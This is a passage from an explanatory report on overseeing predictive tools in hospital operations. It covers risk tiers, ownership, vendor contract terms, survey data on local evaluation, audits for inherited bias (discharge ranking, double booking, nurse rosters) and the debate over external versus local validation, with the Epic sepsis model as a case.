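They also acknowledge that the committee may not know about a model that a vendor has built into a larger product and does not market as an algorithm. This is probably a bigger problem for operations tools than for clinical ones, since a column headed "expected discharges" doesn't look like AI. A hospital can start its inventory by asking its record vendor for a list of every predictive feature that is switched on. Then someone should visit the bed office and ask where each number on the screens comes from.

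For the bed-demand forecast, the inventory entry might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision it informs | Which wards to clear, and whether planned operations go ahead, at the 4 p.m. bed meeting |
| Inputs that depend on local practice | Test orders, ward occupancy |
| Risk tier | Middle |
| Accountable owner | Head of patient flow |
| Clinical owner | Senior emergency nurse |
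| Technical owner | Named analyst in IT |
| Tool approval | Date, version and any conditions |
| Fallback | Average of the last six weeks for that weekday |
| Next review | In six months, or sooner if the hospital opens or closes a unit |
| Retire when | The bed meeting stops using it, or it does no better than the fallback |

### How Duke and Stanford do it

Duke Health set up its own process, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Oversight, in 2021. Each model goes through development, a silent evaluation, an evaluation of its effectiveness in use, and general deployment, with a review before each move. When Bedoya and colleagues described the process in 2022, they were managing 52 models with it. At UW Health, each sub-committee works out its own tests within common principles. Duke's stages are less flexible, but they make it harder for an impatient department to skip the silent evaluation.

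Stanford Health Care focuses more on whether a tool is worth having. Callahan and colleagues (2024) describe its Fair, Useful and Reliable Models (FURM) assessment. They argue that a tool's benefit depends on the model's output, the rule for acting on it and the staff's capacity to act. The assessment includes simulations of these three factors together, an ethical review and a financial projection. Of the first six tools they assessed, some clinical and some operational, two had moved into planning and implementation.

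Staff capacity matters a great deal for operations tools. Suppose a discharge ranker picks out 30 patients at 8 a.m. and the ward doctors have time to assess ten of them before noon. Another doctor might free more beds that morning, but a better ranking of the other 20 patients would not.

All three accounts come from people who helped build the process they describe, and none compares the results with those of a hospital without such a process. They also come from academic centres with data scientists on staff. Even among such centres, practice varies with resources. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* cites an interview study that classed their governance as "well-defined", "emerging" or "interpersonal", and the last seems to mean relying on personal contacts. Liao and colleagues say they could justify their committee only because several tools already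 needed oversight. A hospital with two forecasting tools can reasonably assign oversight to its existing patient safety committee and one working group.

### How much scrutiny an operations tool needs

No committee has time to examine every tool equally, so most schemes sort tools into risk tiers. *The AI and data rules CIOs won't leave behind in 2026*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a scheme that gives applications from known and trusted vendors a quick review and higher-risk tools a comprehensive one. Trust in a vendor is a poor guide here, because even if a hospital has been happy with a company's record system for ten years, that is no evidence that the company's bed forecast will work on its wards.

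Sorting tools by whether they involve diagnosis or treatment is no better, because it would put every operations tool in the lowest tier. In a *Health Affairs* study of American hospitals, Nong and colleagues found that hospitals using models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to test their models locally than those using models for billing or outpatient follow-up. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that the researchers suggest this reflects a "misperception" that administrative uses carry less risk.

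A scheduling tool at the University of California, San Francisco, used data that included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index to predict missed appointments, and double-booked the slots of patients it predicted would not attend. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, clinicians there concluded that the tool might harm patients. The health system chose instead to offer flexible appointment times, telehealth visits and help with transport or childcare.

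The same prediction can lead staff to double-book an appointment or to offer the patient a lift to the clinic, so the tier has to depend on what staff will do with the prediction. A useful test is to imagine that the output is badly wrong for a week, and to ask how long someone would wait for care and whether anybody would notice in time to put it right.

| Tool and use | If the output is wrong | Who could catch it | Tier |
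|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder calls to likely absentees | Staff waste a call or miss one | Nobody needs to | Low |
| Bed total shown at the bed meeting | Patients board overnight, or beds stay empty | Bed managers, who can see the queue | Middle |
| Nurse head count for next week | A ward starts a shift short | The shift manager, if the float pool has spare nurses | Middle |
| Double booking of likely absentees | Patients lose time with the clinician, perhaps the same groups repeatedly | Nobody before the day | High |
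| Discharge ranker used to choose patients | A patient goes home too early | The assessing clinician, under pressure for beds | High |
| Bed total that cancels operations automatically | Patients lose operations without cause | Nobody | High |

One workable rule is to keep any tool that could delay a patient's care out of the low tier. A low-tier tool needs an inventory entry, an owner and a yearly review. A middle-tier tool also needs local validation and a silent test, with reviews every six months. For the high tier, the committee should also require a search for inherited bias, case sign-off where someone could be harmed, and more frequent reviews. These intervals are a matter of judgement, and a hospital short of analysts might lengthen the middle-tier interval before it drops the silent test.

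A middle-tier error can still affect many patients. A forecast that underestimates demand by one bed every day could leave 365 patients a year waiting in the emergency department because no bed was prepared for them.

### One owner for a shared tool

No one in a hospital is automatically responsible for a bed forecast. Bed managers use it, nursing has to staff the beds, and IT maintains the data feeds. Among American hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 74% said that more than one party was accountable for evaluating it, according to the federal brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). About 66% named a dedicated committee or task force, 60% named department heads and 41% named IT staff. A quarter of hospitals named four parties.

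Chang and colleagues compare this to financial firms, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors form three lines of defence. The comparison is generous because those three groups have different jobs, while a hospital that ticks four boxes on a survey may not have divided the work. If it hasn't, each party can assume that another has looked at the forecast.

The accountable owner of a prediction tool should be the person in charge of the decision it informs. For the bed forecast, that is the head of patient flow, who deals with the consequences of inaccurate totals every day and can tell staff to stop using the forecast. The director of nursing is the natural owner of a staffing forecast, and a senior clinician is the natural owner of a discharge-ranking tool.

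The IT department is well suited to be the tool's technical owner but not its accountable owner, because its analysts will notice a broken data feed but are less likely to hear that the hospital is about to open a same-day treatment unit. The clinical owner needs the authority to halt the tool on safety grounds, and in England the clinical safety officer could take that role. Since none of these people is likely to be at work at 3 a.m., the site manager on duty needs standing permission to switch to the fallback.

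One drawback of having a single owner is that the manager who fought to buy a tool may be the last to admit that it has stopped working. It helps if the tool's approval expires on the review date unless the committee renews it. The owner then has to bring evidence that the tool still works, and nobody else has to argue for removing it.

### What to get from the vendor in writing

A committee can judge a bought tool only on what the vendor discloses. In a late-2025 survey of 182 hospital leaders by Black Book Research, which the Advisory Board (2025) reports, 80% said that vendors' AI claims were hard to verify without formal governance. With the federal model cards ending, the contract is the main place left to secure the information. Four things belong in it:

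- A description of the training population, with the hospitals, the years, the number of patients and the share who had the outcome. The vendor should also define the outcome, because a hospital needs to know if "discharges" include deaths. A list of inputs lets staff spot any, such as test orders, that depend on local habits.
- Local test data. The hospital needs the right to run the model on its own past records, and then in silent mode, before the final payment. It should receive the individual predictions and not just a summary AUROC. The contract should also set a bed error above which the hospital can leave without penalty.
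- Notice of updates, perhaps 30 days ahead, with test results for the new version and the right to keep the old one meanwhile. This covers retrained models, which need their own approval.
- Prediction logs that record the time, model version, inputs and probability for every prediction, in a form the hospital can export and keep after the contract ends.

Vendors may resist keeping a log of predictions because of the cost, but the files are small. Scoring twenty patients every hour produces about 175,000 rows a year. If a dashboard overwrites the 4 p.m. forecast at 5 p.m. and there is no log, the hospital can't compare the earlier forecast with what happened. The hospital should keep at least two winters of predictions, because comparing January with July confuses drift with seasonal change.

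*AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a scoping review, recommends asking for evidence that the local workflow can accommodate the tool without creating new safety burdens. No vendor can supply that evidence alone. The review treats adopting AI as a change to a service rather than a software purchase, and Stanford does the same in practice.

A small hospital may have little power to change a large company's standard contract. Its best chance is before it signs or renews, and buying jointly with other hospitals may help. If the vendor still refuses to provide logs, someone in the bed office can calculate the bed error by writing down the 4 p.m. forecast each day and, later, the number of beds the hospital needed.

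### How many hospitals do this

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's (AHA) annual survey of hospital IT. Chang and colleagues used its data to estimate that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI integrated with their health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Among those hospitals, the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. The AHA's examples of scheduling are predicting missed appointments and the use of reserved blocks of time. The AHA did not ask specifically about bed or staffing forecasts, so we cannot tell from the survey how common those are.

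The AHA also asked what share of their models the hospitals had evaluated on their own or their health system's data.

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Evaluated at least a few models | Evaluated all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

The right-hand column is more useful because the left-hand one includes as successes hospitals that tested only their sepsis alert. Even a hospital that tested "most" of its models may not have tested the one that predicts missed appointments.

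Many of the remaining hospitals said that they did not know whether they had evaluated their tools for accuracy (15%) or bias (21%), or monitored them (18%). The respondent was typically the chief information officer, so these answers suggest that in many hospitals nobody reports the results upwards.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports slightly lower figures from the same survey, probably because it also included hospitals whose models were not integrated with the record. Of the hospitals using models, 47% carried out all three kinds of evaluation on most or all of their models, and 33% carried out none of the three on that many.

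Two sets of figures exist for the share of hospitals that evaluated their models in 2023. Nong and colleagues report 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias in *Health Affairs*, while Chang and colleagues report 80% and 73% from the same survey. The difference almost certainly comes from what counts as evaluating. In the federal brief, the 80% combines 63% that tested all or most of their models with 17% that tested only some or a few. For bias, the split is 44% and 29%. The *Health Affairs* figures therefore match the stricter measure, exactly for bias and within two points for accuracy. The wording also fits, since Nong and colleagues write of hospitals that "systematically" evaluated their models, in a passage quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025).

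Hospitals reported all of these numbers themselves, and they may have overstated their evaluation because of the attention to algorithmic bias. MedTech Dive notes this limitation of the *Health Affairs* study. Only 51% of hospitals answered in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers for size, ownership and similar traits, but weighting cannot correct for hospitals that did not answer because they had nothing good to report.

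Independent hospitals are much less likely than hospitals in larger systems to evaluate or monitor their predictive AI. In 2024, 41% of the independent hospitals that used it evaluated accuracy, 31% evaluated bias and 38% monitored their models, compared with 76%, 62% and 62% of hospitals in larger systems. (Chang and colleagues do not label this breakdown, but its values fit the "all or most" measure.) The gap in accuracy testing grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024. Hospital size made less difference. Among hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, 65% evaluated accuracy, compared with 74% of the largest.

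Some of that gap may not be real. Because the AHA accepts evaluation on data from the "hospital or health system", a test at a system's main hospital could count for every small hospital it owns, even if the tool was never validated locally at those hospitals. Funding is a simpler explanation. In the Black Book survey, small hospitals set aside a median of 2.3% of their IT quality and safety budgets for AI governance, compared with 6.8% at large systems.

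Newer data cover use but not evaluation. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report that 69% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used predictive AI and 53% used AI for scheduling. The survey had a 55% response rate. Neither figure shows a decline. The 69% includes tools outside the health record, with "don't know" answers counted as no. The 53% is a share of all hospitals, and the comparable figure for 2024 is roughly 48%.

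The AHA (2025) asked about evaluation again that year and added a question on whether hospitals have information about how developers built and tested their tools, but Richwine and colleagues do not report the answers. For 2026, the AHA (2026) also added AI agents that complete tasks on their own, with a scheduling agent as its example. An agent that can move or cancel appointments without a scheduler's approval belongs in the high tier from its first day of use.

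## Finding bias inherited from past practice

A search for inherited bias tests whether a model has learned unfair patterns from the records of past practice. A model trained on those records predicts what will happen if staff carry on as before. Bed managers need that prediction, but it is a poor guide to who should get help, because past practice may have given some patients and staff less than they needed.

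*Machine Learning, Health Disparities, and Causal Reasoning* (Goodman, Goel and Cullen, 2018) describes two ways a model can harm a disadvantaged group. It may predict less accurately for that group, for instance because the training data include few of its members, or it may accurately predict an outcome that unfair treatment has shaped. Collecting more data can help with inaccuracy, but not when the model is predicting the wrong outcome.

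### What operational records leave out

Length of stay runs from admission to discharge, so it includes days when a patient is well enough to leave but is waiting for a nursing home place or for an insurer to confirm cover. In *Racial/ethnic and socioeconomic variations in hospital length of stay*, Ghosh, Geisler and Ibrahim analysed 1.43 million discharges in New York State in 2014. After they adjusted for age, illness, insurance and hospital, Black patients who went home stayed an average of 5.23 days and white patients 4.98. Patients from the poorest postal codes who went home stayed 0.16 days longer than those from the wealthiest.

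The pattern varied by group and by insurance. Hispanic and white patients stayed about equally long, and among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, Black patients went home slightly sooner than white patients. A hospital therefore has to check its own records to find out which group stays longer.

We also cannot tell how much of the extra time was waiting. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that hospitals may underdiagnose illness in minority patients. If so, some of the gap reflects sickness that the adjustment missed. Unadjusted gaps are an even worse measure of unfairness. In *Racial Disparities in Transcatheter Edge-to-Edge Repair Versus Open Mitral Valve Surgery*, Black patients stayed more than two days longer than white patients on average, but adjustment reduced the difference to about 6%.

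A gap of a quarter of a day in average predicted stay can create a larger disparity in who gets help when staff apply a cut-off. Suppose a model's predicted stays follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of one day, and average 0.25 days longer for Black patients than for white patients. If staff offer help to the patients with the shortest predicted stays, a cut-off that includes 10% of white patients includes only about 6% of Black patients.

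The day the clinical team judged the patient medically ready to leave is a better target for choosing whom to help. A second model can then predict how long the patient will wait after that day, and why. Total length of stay is still the right target for counting occupied beds, since a patient waiting for a nursing home still occupies a hospital bed. A hospital that doesn't record the readiness date can start now, and meanwhile ask clinicians to review a sample of past stays and mark when the waiting began.

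Admission records have a similar flaw, because a doctor's decision to admit a borderline patient depends partly on whether a bed is free. Suppose that out of every ten such patients, doctors admit six when the hospital has room and three when it is full. If the hospital was full on half the days in the training data, a model that ignores occupancy learns an admission probability of 0.45. It forecasts 4.5 beds for the next ten patients, although doctors would admit six if the hospital had room. The low forecast then looks like evidence that the hospital needs fewer beds.

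The first correction is to count decisions to admit instead of ward arrivals, so that patients who never reached a ward are included. That still misses patients whom doctors sent home because the hospital was full. To estimate their need, analysts can train the model with occupancy as an input, then set occupancy to an ordinary level when they forecast demand. This works only if the records include enough days with free beds to show what doctors do when the hospital isn't full.

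Even a forecast of total beds needed can affect groups unequally. In the New York data, 84.6% of Black patients and 72.5% of white patients were admitted as emergencies, while white patients were more likely to have a planned admission. At a hospital with a similar mix, Black patients would be more likely to board in the emergency department when forecasts are too low, and white patients would be more likely to have operations cancelled when forecasts are too high.

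Rosters show how many nurses a manager assigned, not how many the ward needed. If a ward that needed six nurses ran with five all winter, a model trained on its rosters will predict that it needs five. A better target is the hours of nursing care the patients required, based on their number and level of dependency. Where nobody recorded that, the hospital can at least add unfilled shifts, overtime and calls to the float pool to the roster totals.

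### The Chicago discharge model

A data team at the University of Chicago Medicine nearly put a tool with the length-of-stay problem into use. Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018) present the case as a hypothetical in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* and explain at the end that it comes from a real project there. Marshall Chin, a co-author and physician at the hospital, gives a fuller account in UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*.

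A hospital wanted to send patients home as soon as they were ready. It planned to predict who was likely to leave early and assign those patients case managers, who would deal with anything that might delay their discharge. The team first built the model on clinical data, then found that adding postal codes made it more accurate. But patients from poor or predominantly African American neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the model would have ranked them lower for help. The extra case managers would have gone to a mostly white, better-educated and more affluent group.

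Two patients with the same illness are both medically ready to leave on day four. One goes home that day, and the other waits until day six because nobody has arranged care at home. A model trained on many such records predicts a four-day stay for patients like the first and a six-day stay for patients like the second. Under the hospital's plan, the case manager goes to the patient with the shorter prediction, who has no delay to remove. Retraining on the results could then reinforce the gap.

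Both predictions in this example are correct, so a test of accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) argue more generally in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning for Clinical Risk Prediction* that standard fairness measures cannot detect a badly chosen target or the unequal effects of what staff do with a prediction. They included prolonged length of stay among the outcomes they tested.

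The Chicago team noticed the problem in time. In Chin's account, the data analysts saw it first and then went to the hospital's diversity and equity committee, while Rajkomar and colleagues credit the two groups with identifying it together. They went on to design a checklist for building and deploying models. Neither account reports the gain in accuracy or how many patients would have lost out, so the size of the harm avoided is unknown.

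Taking the postal code back out might have helped, but other inputs carry much of the same information. In the New York data, 30.1% of Black patients and 10.4% of white patients had Medicaid, so a patient's insurance gives a model some information about race and income. Rajkomar and colleagues deliberately don't recommend leaving out group membership to make a model fair. They point to a model that could identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors cannot do, and they warn that removing inputs can make predictions worse for everyone.

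A better fix would have been to change the rule so that case managers went to the patients with the longest expected wait after medical readiness. The same postal code could then have directed help towards poorer neighbourhoods. Chin instead suggests adjusting the cut-offs so that each group receives an equal share of case managers. That would work even without a readiness date, but cut-offs that differ by race are legally risky in the United States, and an equal share is still too small for a group that faces more delays.

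### Double booking and longer waits for Black patients

When a clinic double-books, the most efficient schedule puts the patients least likely to attend into the double-booked slots or the slots just after them, where waits are longest. In the United States, Black patients have on average been more likely to miss appointments, for reasons that include low income, so they get more of these slots.

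*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with five patients and four half-hour slots. The table adds numbers to that example and assumes that everyone who attends is on time and each visit takes exactly half an hour.

| Slot | Patients | Chance of attending | Average wait for those who attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | One non-Black patient | 90% | None |
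| 9:30 | Two Black patients | 60% each | 9 minutes |
| 10:00 | One Black patient | 60% | 11 minutes |
| 10:30 | One non-Black patient | 90% | 6 minutes |

If both patients come at 9:30, which happens 36% of the time, one of them waits half an hour and the delay carries over to the 10:00 patient. On average, the Black patients who attend wait nearly ten minutes and the others about three. The waits differ even though the model is perfectly calibrated for both groups, because the schedule gives longer waits to the group with lower attendance. A Black patient who always attends may still get a crowded slot if the model has too little history to predict that.

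Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied the problem with data from a large specialty clinic. Under the standard scheduling method, Black patients waited about 30% longer than other patients. The researchers then compared several remedies by the gap that remained and by "schedule cost", a weighted total of patients' waiting time and the provider's idle time and overtime. Shanklin and colleagues give the results:

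| Method | Remaining gap in average wait | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that all patients are equally likely to attend | None | 14% |
| Remove socio-economic inputs from the prediction | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not statistically significant | 1% |

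Removing postal code, marital status and employment from the model left a third of the original racial gap, because a patient's record of missed appointments also correlates with race. The most effective remedy also cost the least. It kept the same predictions, changed what the schedule was designed to minimise, and used race explicitly.

Shanklin and colleagues urge clinics to get over their "squeamishness" about using race this way, and they thought American law was less likely to forbid it in scheduling than in diagnosis. Their view of the law looks optimistic for a hospital that takes federal money, since the general ban on race discrimination covers all of its operations. A clinic should take legal advice before trying this. Shanklin and colleagues also say the method that minimises individuals' waits largely avoids the trade-off between fairness and efficiency. That overstates the benefit,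 because the method does barely better than deleting the inputs.

Another race-neutral option is to limit how long anyone can wait. *Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (2024) proposes schedules that guarantee each patient a maximum wait. This protects everyone from the worst delays, but Black patients could still wait longer on average within the limit. A clinic can also stop double-booking patients who are likely to miss appointments and help them attend, as the health system in San Francisco did with transport and flexible times. That addresses the cause of missed appointments, though the comparison above does not include the cost of this help.

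*Development of an evidence-based model for predicting patient, provider, and appointment factors* describes a rural health system whose model was trained on 1.26 million appointments. The model's inputs include ethnicity, language and postal code, and it can recommend up to two overbooked slots per provider per day. Some clinics may lose little predictive performance by using fewer inputs. In *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care*, a model for guiding double booking had an AUROC of 0.90 with all its inputs and 0.88 with the top five. A clinic that uses a simpler model would still need to measure patients' waits, because the model can produce the same unequal schedule.

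### Night shifts at a Taiwanese hospital

Past rosters may also have divided work unfairly between staff. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 156 nurses in eight departments of a 671-bed teaching hospital in Taiwan. Managers wrote the rosters by hand from January to June 2023, then used a new scheduler from July to December. The scheduler predicts how much work each nurse can take on, then searches for a roster that meets the rules on rest and minimum staffing and spreads hours, weekends and nights evenly.

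The study's main measure of fairness is the disparate impact ratio, which compares a group's outcome with what it would be under equal treatment. Novices, with less than three years' experience, were 42 of the 156 nurses (26.9%). In the first six months they had 69 of the 164 night shifts the study counted (42.1%), so their share of night shifts was 1.56 times their share of the nurses. Under the scheduler they had 49 of 179 night shifts (27.4%), and the ratio fell to 1.02.

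This version understates the original gap because it compares novices with a workforce that includes them. The more common method compares two separate groups. The 42 novices had 69 night shifts, or 1.64 each, while their 114 colleagues had 95, or 0.83 each. Novices therefore had 1.97 times as many night shifts per nurse as their colleagues. After the change, the ratio was 1.02 by this method too.

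Under the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. For a burden such as night shifts, the upper limit is 1.25 (1/0.8). Shia and colleagues use a range of 0.80 to 1.20 in some places and 0.80 to 1.25 in others. The difference doesn't affect the result here, because the ratios for all four kinds of undesirable shift were 1.35 or more before the change and 1.04 or less after it. In a closer case, a hospital that had not fixed its limit in advance could pick whichever limit its tool passed.

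The counts are a bigger worry. Eight departments with only one nurse each at night would need 1,448 night shifts in six months, but the study reports 164. Novices have 69 events in each of the four categories (nights, weekends, overtime and consecutive nights) before the change and 49 in each afterwards. The first period also has 190 consecutive-night events, more than its total number of night shifts, which is impossible if both figures count shifts. The article doesn't define "event", and its discussion refers to 69 novice nurses when there were only 42.

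Even at face value, the counts are too small to support the claim that the scheduler "completely" eliminated the bias. If the shifts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the novices' later share is about 21% to 34%, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.77 to 1.26. That interval extends beyond both of the study's ranges. The fall from 42.1% is too large for chance alone to explain, but something other than the scheduler could have caused it.

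The study has no control group, so it can't separate the scheduler's effect from seasonal changes, staff turnover or managers taking more care because they knew they were being monitored. Shia and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a before-and-after design, but argue that the large effects make the scheduler a more likely cause. Other causes can also produce large effects. With eight departments, the hospital could have introduced the scheduler in two at a time and compared them with the rest, a design that Rajkomar and colleagues recommend considering for new models.

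The workload model's training data also seem to include the six months of the trial. The model used 1,872 "nurse-quarters" from 2021 to 2023, which is 156 nurses multiplied by 12 quarters, but a model that started work in July could not have learned from that autumn's records. The published accuracy may belong to a later version, or reflect work patterns that the scheduler had already changed. It is also odd that every nurse has three full years of records, since 42 of them had less than three years' experience. These problems cast more doubt on the accuracy of the workload predictions than on the count of night shifts.

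The direction of the result is still believable, because the hospital set the scheduler to spread nights evenly and it probably did. Years of experience was the second most influential input to the workload model, so the even distribution came from the allocation rule rather than from ignoring experience. But the study reports the ratios only by experience. The scheduler also uses a "professionalism score" based 35% on performance evaluations, and an unfair manager's ratings could affect assignments without changing the ratio for novices.

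### How to audit a tool for inherited bias

An audit should trace how the recorded data affect which people wait longer or get less help. The analyst needs help from someone who knows the work, such as a discharge coordinator or scheduler, and the hospital should also involve patients or staff from the groups at risk. For a tool that ranks patients for discharge in the United States, the written results can help show that the hospital made reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination.

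1. Question the target. Write down the decision that the tool informs and what staff would ideally know when they make it. Compare that with what the training data record, and ask the people who do the work what else affects the number. If the tool uses total length of stay to decide who gets help, change the target before going further.

2. Examine the proxies. Ask why each important input predicts the outcome. Then train a simple model to predict race, language or income from the tool's inputs. If its AUROC is well above 0.5, deleting the obvious fields will leave much of the information in place. Run the tool with and without each suspect input, and see who gains or loses a place on the list as well as what happens to accuracy.

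3. Compare errors and allocations by group. This requires data on race, language or experience, so the hospital should keep them for the audit even if the tool doesn't use them. Choose the groups and the acceptable limits before looking at the results.

4. Change the target, the allocation rule or the action that staff take. The action is often the easiest to change, since a clinic can replace a double booking with a phone call without touching the model.

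5. Recheck on records that played no part in choosing the change. Include the groups that were doing well before, because a repair can move the harm to someone else. The hospital should repeat the audit after launch, when it can measure real waits.

Step 3 takes the most work, and what to compare depends on the tool:

| Tool | Errors to compare | Allocations to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge ranker | Predicted and actual days to medical readiness | Share of each group that gets a case manager or an early assessment |
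| Missed-appointment model | Predicted and actual attendance | Share double-booked, and minutes spent waiting |
| Bed forecast | Average signed error for emergency and planned admissions | Hours boarding, and cancelled operations |
| Nurse scheduler | Forecast and required hours on each ward | Nights, weekends and refused requests per nurse |

*External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* tests a model built into the health records of 12 community clinics in north Texas, and measures discrimination and calibration separately by patients' self-reported race and ethnicity. Other clinics can use the same method to check a model's errors. A clinic that double-books would also have to check which patients are given the double-booked slots, because a model can pass these tests and still produce the schedule in the five-patient example.

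Small groups make the comparison unreliable. Estimating a share near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 385 patients, so a hospital may have to combine several months of records for a minority language group. Ratios can also mislead when the event is rare. If staff double-book 2% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio is 2, but the difference is one patient in a hundred. The audit should report the difference in percentage points or minutes next to the ratio.

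No tool can be fair in every sense at once. Rajkomar and colleagues distinguish equal outcomes, equal performance (the model is as accurate for one group as for another) and equal allocation (each group gets its proportionate share). Some of these are mathematically incompatible when the outcome is more common in one group than in another. In the five-patient example, the predictions are accurate for both groups, but giving the crowded slots to the patients least likely to attend makes the allocation unequal.

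The committee therefore has to choose how to compare groups, and it can sensibly base that choice on what the tool allocates. If the tool allocates waiting time or night shifts, equal shares matter most, because nobody needs these burdens. If it allocates help, the shares should follow need, which may be unequal. Comparing errors is useful only when the record fairly reflects that need. Rajkomar and colleagues give the example of African American women with chest pain, whom doctors historically sent for cardiac catheterisation too rarely. A model that matched those decisions perfectly would be rated as accurate even though it repeated the mistake.

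## Testing a tool on the hospital's own data before use

A tool that passes a bias audit may still forecast badly on the wards where it would be used. Vendors usually offer results from other hospitals as reassurance, but researchers disagree about how much to rely on those results.

### The case for replacing external validation

External validation tests a model on data from places other than the one where its developers built it. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, argue that it cannot show whether a model will work in a particular hospital now. They set out the argument at greater length in *All models are local* (2023). It has five premises:

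1. Researchers tend to choose external data because they can get them. The hospitals that supply the data may not resemble the hospitals that will use the model.
2. Patients, equipment and record-keeping differ between hospitals and change over time. A good result at a few hospitals therefore describes only those hospitals in that period.
3. Operational inputs, such as which tests staff order, make the problem worse. A model that uses them will not work everywhere, and perhaps should not. If a readmission model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.
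4. A model is useful only if staff make better decisions with it, and staff in different hospitals act on the same output in different ways. An AUROC from elsewhere contains no information about that.
5. Companies sell one model across many regions and countries, so nobody can identify every population in advance and test the model on each.

Youssef and colleagues conclude that each hospital should test a model on its own data before using it, repeat the test regularly and update the model when its performance falls. Software companies already work this way and call it machine learning operations, or MLOps.

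Youssef and colleagues argue that a hospital should test a model locally even if it did well at a similar hospital. Nobody has a validated measure of how similar two hospitals are, they write, and two hospitals with the same kinds of patients can have very different workflows. An admission model performed poorly when researchers moved it from one American children's hospital to another, which supports their argument.

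The premises are convincing, but they show only that external validation is not enough. *All models are local* also suggests that external validation may not be necessary, which does not follow. The fourth premise also counts against most local tests, because running a model on a hospital's past records shows how accurate it would have been, but not what bed managers would have done with the forecasts.

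### What results from other hospitals are good for

Van Calster and colleagues also think no model is ever simply "validated", but they draw nearly the opposite practical conclusion. They want more external validation, at many sites, so buyers can see how much a model's performance varies.

One example is a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries and found an average AUROC of 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87 for a new site. The interval for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.23 to 1.89, so at a new hospital the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many. A hospital can learn how much the model's performance varies before it spends money on a local test.

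External validation is worth keeping, mainly because a hospital has to choose between products before it has local results for any of them, and a small hospital may not have the analysts to test more than one. Outside researchers are also more likely than a vendor to question how the vendor defined the outcome. Some models perform well outside the health system that developed them. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health, on 205,005 encounters in another health system's emergency departments and found AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960.

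Some of the disagreement is about terminology. When a hospital tests a purchased model on its own records, the test can be called local validation, because the data are the hospital's own, or external validation, because the model was developed on data from elsewhere. In practice, a hospital can use other hospitals' results to draw up a shortlist of tools and its own results to decide whether to switch one on.

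### The Epic sepsis model and two Epic operations tools

The best-known example in this debate is a clinical model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health records software, released it in 2018. According to Youssef and colleagues, Epic reported AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later independent studies found 0.60 to 0.64.

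A University of Michigan team tested Epic's sepsis model on almost 40,000 hospital stays and traced part of the gap between its claimed and measured accuracy to how Epic had defined the outcome. Epic had trained the model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis, but clinicians miss some cases, as the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis.

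Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and let hospitals fit it to their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it at four health systems that had done so. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran in the background on the same patients. Epic had also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, so the improvement cannot be attributed to local fitting alone.

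Local fitting did not make the scores comparable between hospitals either. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed to act on scores of 14 or more and another on scores of 37 or more. A hospital that copies another's cut-off could therefore miss many patients or send its staff too many alerts.

Epic's operations tools have had less attention. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) found two independent studies of Epic's model for predicting missed appointments. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.77, but the studies averaged 0.62, and the larger one, with 92,457 patients, found 0.58. A clinic that used the model to choose which patients to double-book would do little better than choosing at random.

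Epic's model for predicting which emergency patients will need a bed did much better, with an AUROC of 0.84 among 329,194 patients at one Boston hospital. Epic had published no figure for comparison. The two tools performed very differently even though they come from the same company, so a hospital's good results with one don't justify skipping tests of the other.

### How refitting rescued a model in Leiden

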